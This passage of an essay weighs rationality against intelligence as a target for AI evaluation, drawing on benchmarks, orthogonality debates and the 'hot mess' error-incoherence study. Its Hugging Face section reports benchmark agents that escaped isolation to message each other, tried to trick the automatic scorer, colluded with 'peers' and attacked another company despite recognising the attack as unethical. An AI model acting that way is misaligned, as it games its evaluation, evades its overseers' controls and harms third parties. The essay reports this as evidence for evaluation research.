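Much of the evidence suggests that rationality scores overlap heavily with general capability. In STEER, performance closely followed the number of parameters. Zhou and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between model size and rationality, and mostly positive correlations among the domains they tested. The main exception was the emotion and motivation part of the psychology domain, which was scored from questionnaires. In STEER-ME, calibration measures correlated with accuracy, so Raman and colleagues mainly discuss accuracy.

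Some results, however, suggest that these tests measure something capability scores miss. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave fewer rational answers about preferences, so a capability score would have predicted the wrong ranking on those questions. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness differed from performance on the tasks. Neither result shows that the extra information is useful. The models' preferences may look irrational only because of the scoring or the format, and a measure can differ from capability without predicting anything important.

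To find out, researchers would need three measures of the same models: a capability score, a rationality score and performance in real work. Suppose they measure how well many models buy supplies for a company. Capability correlates with performance at 0.7 and rationality at 0.6. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores, together they explain this share of the variance in performance:

(0.7² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × *r*) / (1 − *r*²)

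Capability scores alone explain 49% of the variance in performance. If capability and rationality scores correlate at 0.8, adding rationality raises this only to 49.4%, so the rationality test is hardly worth running. If they correlate at 0.5, adding rationality raises it to 57%. A rationality score can therefore predict performance well on its own but add almost nothing to what capability scores already predict.

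None of the four benchmarks (STEER, STEER-ME, "Rationality Check!" and the one by Bini and colleagues) includes this comparison. They show that models answer rationality questions differently, but not that these differences help predict how well a model will make decisions once its general capability is known.

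## Whether rationality is the better target

Existing benchmarks do not show whether rationality scores improve on capability scores as a guide to real decisions, so the case for rationality as a target rests largely on argument. Its parts come from different authors, and together they make five steps:

1. An evaluation should track what matters when a system acts.
2. What matters when a system acts is the quality of its beliefs and choices.
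3. Intelligence scores do not settle that quality.
4. Evaluators can score rationality against stated norms, whereas a general factor depends on which tests and which people or models are in the sample.
5. Therefore evaluators should measure rationality, either first or as well.

The premises support a weak version of the conclusion much better than a strong one. The weak version is that evaluators should keep testing abilities and add tests of rationality. The strong version is that rationality tests should replace intelligence tests as the main way of ranking AI systems.

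### Testing the premises

Raman and colleagues rely on the first premise when they ask for a check on an agent's economic decisions before anyone trusts the agent. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) hold more broadly that evaluation should follow real-world use. They compare models' scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles with their standing on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Users do not always prefer the model with the higher puzzle score. But users' votes also depend on style, so the mismatch does not show that the puzzles are the worse measure.

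The premise suits a company choosing an assistant. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to find out the most the model can do, even if the model never does that much in ordinary use.

Russell comes closest to defending the second premise, because he judges an agent by how well it acts given what it has perceived and can compute. But a system can reason well from poor information. For example, two forecasters could work in a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100. The first has no instruments and gives a 30% chance of rain every day, which is coherent and perfectly calibrated. The second has radar, which picks out 30 days as wet and 70 as dry. This forecaster is overconfident and gives a 100% chance of rain on the "wet" days and 0% on the "dry" ones, but it rains on 24 of the 30 "wet" days and 6 of the 70 "dry" ones.

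The forecaster without instruments has an average Brier score of 0.42, and the one with radar has a score of 0.24 (lower is better). A farmer should listen to the forecaster with radar, although the other makes better use of the information it has. When a system acts, its knowledge and abilities therefore matter as well as how well it uses them.

Stanovich and West defend the third premise for people. The evidence for AI models is thinner, but the premise would be true even if the two traits were closely related. If capability and rationality both followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.9 across models, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would still be the less rational one about 14% of the time. Such reversals would be more common among models of similar capability, which are the ones buyers usually have to choose between.

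The fourth premise is true of individual rationality tests, because a model that gives incoherent probabilities has made an error regardless of which other models took the test. A general factor, however, can change when researchers add models to the sample, an objection raised in the ADeLe paper.

But the premise compares rationality tests at their best with only one way of measuring ability. An ability test scored with an answer key also gives a model the same mark regardless of how other models do. Overall scores for rationality and intelligence both depend on someone's choice of weights, and some of the norms of rationality are disputed.

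### Replacing intelligence or adding to it

The strong conclusion requires the second premise in its strictest form, that nothing matters except the quality of a system's beliefs and choices. The example of the two forecasters shows that this premise is false. If intelligence is the same thing as rationality, as on Russell's account, replacing one with the other would change little except the target's name.

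Rationality and intelligence may also not be identical. In the philosophy student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan argues that good performance can occur without intelligence. For example, a student might solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a taught procedure, or a homeowner might make a lot of money because local house prices happen to rise. An evaluator could expose the homeowner's luck by testing the same person in many markets, but it is harder to detect the student's lack of intelligence this way, because a reliable procedure succeeds wherever it applies. A developer who only wants correct solutions may not care whether a program is intelligent or just follows a procedure until it meets a problem that the procedure does not fit.

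The weak conclusion requires only that rationality tests provide something useful that ability tests leave out. One advantage is that evaluators can check forecasts for consistency before anyone knows the outcome. This advantage does not depend on how scores on the two kinds of test correlate.

### What ability scores are still good for

Evaluators cannot test a system on every job in advance, and a broad ability score helps them predict how it will do on jobs they have not tested. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlations among 12 benchmarks averaged 0.73. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.73, a model's total on 11 of them would correlate with its score on the twelfth at about 0.84:

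11 × 0.73 / √(11 + 110 × 0.73) ≈ 0.84

The total would then account for about 71% of the variance on a benchmark it did not include. This holds only for new tasks that resemble the old ones, and benchmarks resemble one another more than they resemble a month of office work. Still, rationality tests have a much shorter record as predictors.

Ability also affects how much harm a system could do, even if it decides badly. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a system's effective capability in pursuing a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In arbitrary units, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30. A more coherent system with a capability of 20 that applies 90% has only 18, so the less coherent system would be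 the more dangerous opponent.

A person can make the decisions for a model, so a criminal who plans well can use a model that writes excellent malware but plans badly. Safety evaluators therefore need to test a system's abilities regardless of how it scores on rationality.

### Orthogonality and two senses of intelligence

A more rational AI may not be safer. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, so the thesis applies directly to instrumental rationality. A machine could be very good at finding ways to reach its goal even if that goal was to count grains of sand. If Bostrom is right, a high score for instrumental rationality does not show that a system's goals are acceptable.

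*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Bostrom's original arguments support the orthogonality thesis only as a theoretical possibility, but that people use it as if it made hostile AI likely. The possibility is enough to show that evaluators have to test goals separately, but not to estimate how often bad goals will occur.

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

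They argue that an AI would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, to escape human control. It would have to step back from its task and consider the wider situation. But people who can do that can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful for general intelligence. The thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence, but it has no information about anything outside the board and is not a danger to anyone.

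Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, much improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual story about AI risk, the program could realise that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But it could never realise that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the last two.

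A defender of the risk argument can accept that the program would have all these thoughts. It might understand exactly why people condemn bribery and still not care. Agents also judge possible new goals by the goals they already have. Few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, however well they understood its effects. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI could have moral insight without the motivation to act on it, but say this needs its own defence. They also point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection.

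Intelligent people can reflect on their goals, but some do so and remain cruel. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some highly intelligent systems could keep a bad goal. Müller and Cannon are right that the risk argument often uses the word "intelligence" loosely, but this does not show that a generally intelligent system would be safe.

The dispute changes little for evaluators. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is close to what many rationality tests measure. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

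### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The research organisation METR investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

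In much of this, the agents pursued a goal effectively. They divided up the work and shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An evaluator who scored only their coordination would have rated them highly for behaviour that harmed another company.

More accurate beliefs can make an agent with a bad aim either less harmful or more harmful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they wrongly thought it would also check whether they had obtained those answers in the intended way. If they had known that OpenAI had not set up that check, they could have submitted the answers immediately, and the attack might not have happened. They would still have cheated, though. And if the check had existed, more accurate beliefs about it might have helped them avoid detection.

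METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A written ethics test might have missed this problem, because the agents could state a moral objection and then act against it. METR's counts are approximate because its investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

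### Whether errors are consistent or random

AI systems can also cause harm without pursuing any consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory (2023) holds that as agents become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to explain by a single goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study he worked on, examined whether models make the same errors each time they attempt a task.

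A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias. If its readings jump around each time someone steps on it, it has variance. Hägele and colleagues split models' errors in the same way and define error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is different from having beliefs or preferences that conflict with each other. A model that gave the same contradictory probabilities every time would have incoherent beliefs but zero error-incoherence.

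For programming tasks, the researchers ran each task 30 times and recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed. If a model passes a check with probability *p*, the average error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The table applies this to three imaginary models and two checks:

| Model | Passes check A | Passes check B | Average error | Error-incoherence |
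|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same check | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fails either check half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rarely fails either check | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model with by far the fewest errors has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, so a model with a high score may still be very reliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all released in 2025. The models repaired software and answered science and general-knowledge questions from GPQA and MMLU, as well as questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

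Their clearest result is that errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer. This was true across questions, but harder questions usually take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question or programming task. The half of the attempts with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than the other half, although accuracy was similar.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between length and randomness may reflect the questions more than the models. A short argument might make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one could lead to several others. If so, longer attempts would vary more even if the models never lost track of the task. The link would remain, but its cause would be uncertain.

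The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy MMLU questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so more of the remaining error was random. The study also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which one group rated people, animals, organisations and AI models for intelligence and another group rated them for coherence. Those rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent.

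Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, like industrial accidents, and less likely to come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. He also argued that the small networks failed because they lacked ability, so their failures are poor evidence about a capable system with bad aims. A very powerful model that made very few errors could also count as highly incoherent if those errors were random.

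One of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings that compared systems of different intelligence. But those two were the small networks and the survey of opinions. In the third, the only one that used full language models, the result depended on how hard the questions were. The researcher also defended extrapolating from small systems, arguing that such trends have often held as language models grew. The team accepted that parts of its blog post overstated what the results meant for AI safety and that "coherence" had been a confusing word. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

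*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An evaluator who knew only the overall figure would not know what to fix.

The industrial-accident forecast also leaves out bias that comes from a training objective that differs from what the designers intended. Hägele and colleagues think this hardly affected their own tasks, but worry that it could cause most of the remaining error as models improve. The Hugging Face attack may be an example, since the agents were trying to get a passing score by illegitimate means. Over 90% of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They influenced one another, so their decisions were not independent, but their behaviour was far from random.

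Random errors are often easier to correct than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but not for irreversible actions, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Evaluators cannot distinguish the two kinds of error if they ask each question only once, so they should repeat questions and report how much the answers vary.

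### Generality and wisdom as alternatives

Dhar and colleagues would stop measuring intelligence without putting rationality in its place. They argue that intelligence testing combines three assumptions: that AI should do many different tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that a real trait called intelligence explains success. They keep only the first and call it generality. On their basic definition, a model's generality is its expected performance across the tasks it may face:

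generality of model *M* = average of *M*'s performance on task *t*, with tasks drawn from a distribution Q

This avoids the question of whether models have a single underlying ability. Dhar and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for testing models on many tasks. With *n* related tasks, the guaranteed limit on the gap between test results and performance on new tasks shrinks by a factor of about √*n*. With 25 tasks, the limit would be a fifth of what it is with one, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones.

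Somebody still has to choose Q, so generality has the same weighting problem as other overall scores. Generality is also close to what Legg and Hutter call intelligence. Dhar and colleagues therefore offer an alternative to treating intelligence as a hidden trait, but their approach differs little from testing ability.

They recognise that an average can mislead, because a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They therefore propose a second measure. With tasks ordered by difficulty, it is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes around their average difficulty. On its own, this measure can give a weaker system a higher score. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores about 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. Evaluators would therefore also have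 to report the level of difficulty a system can handle.

Generality and rationality also overlap only partly, though both emphasize practical use. A model could do well on average at legal, medical and financial tasks but change its advice when a client rewords a question. An evaluator could add reworded questions to the tasks, but would then be using a rationality test to measure generality.

Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues proposed another target, wisdom, in a 2024 paper on building wise machines. They argue that AI needs better metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage its own thinking, to handle problems that are too ambiguous, unfamiliar or complex for ordinary analysis. This includes recognising the limits of its knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the situation.

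Wisdom covers decisions that formal standards handle poorly. Suppose three siblings disagree about whether their father should move into a care home. They have different values, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely he is to cope. An AI adviser could reason consistently from one sibling's preferences and still give bad advice because it never asked what the father wanted. A test of wisdom could penalise that omission, but a test of expected utility that took the sibling's preferences as given would not.

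But wisdom is harder to score. Human raters may disagree about the best advice, and a language model can learn to sound humble and considerate without recognising which questions it can't answer well. Some parts of wisdom are easier to measure as rationality. For example, evaluators can check whether a model's confidence is lower on questions it is likely to get wrong. To measure the other parts, they would need to observe what a system does as well as what it says, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had recognised that they should not.
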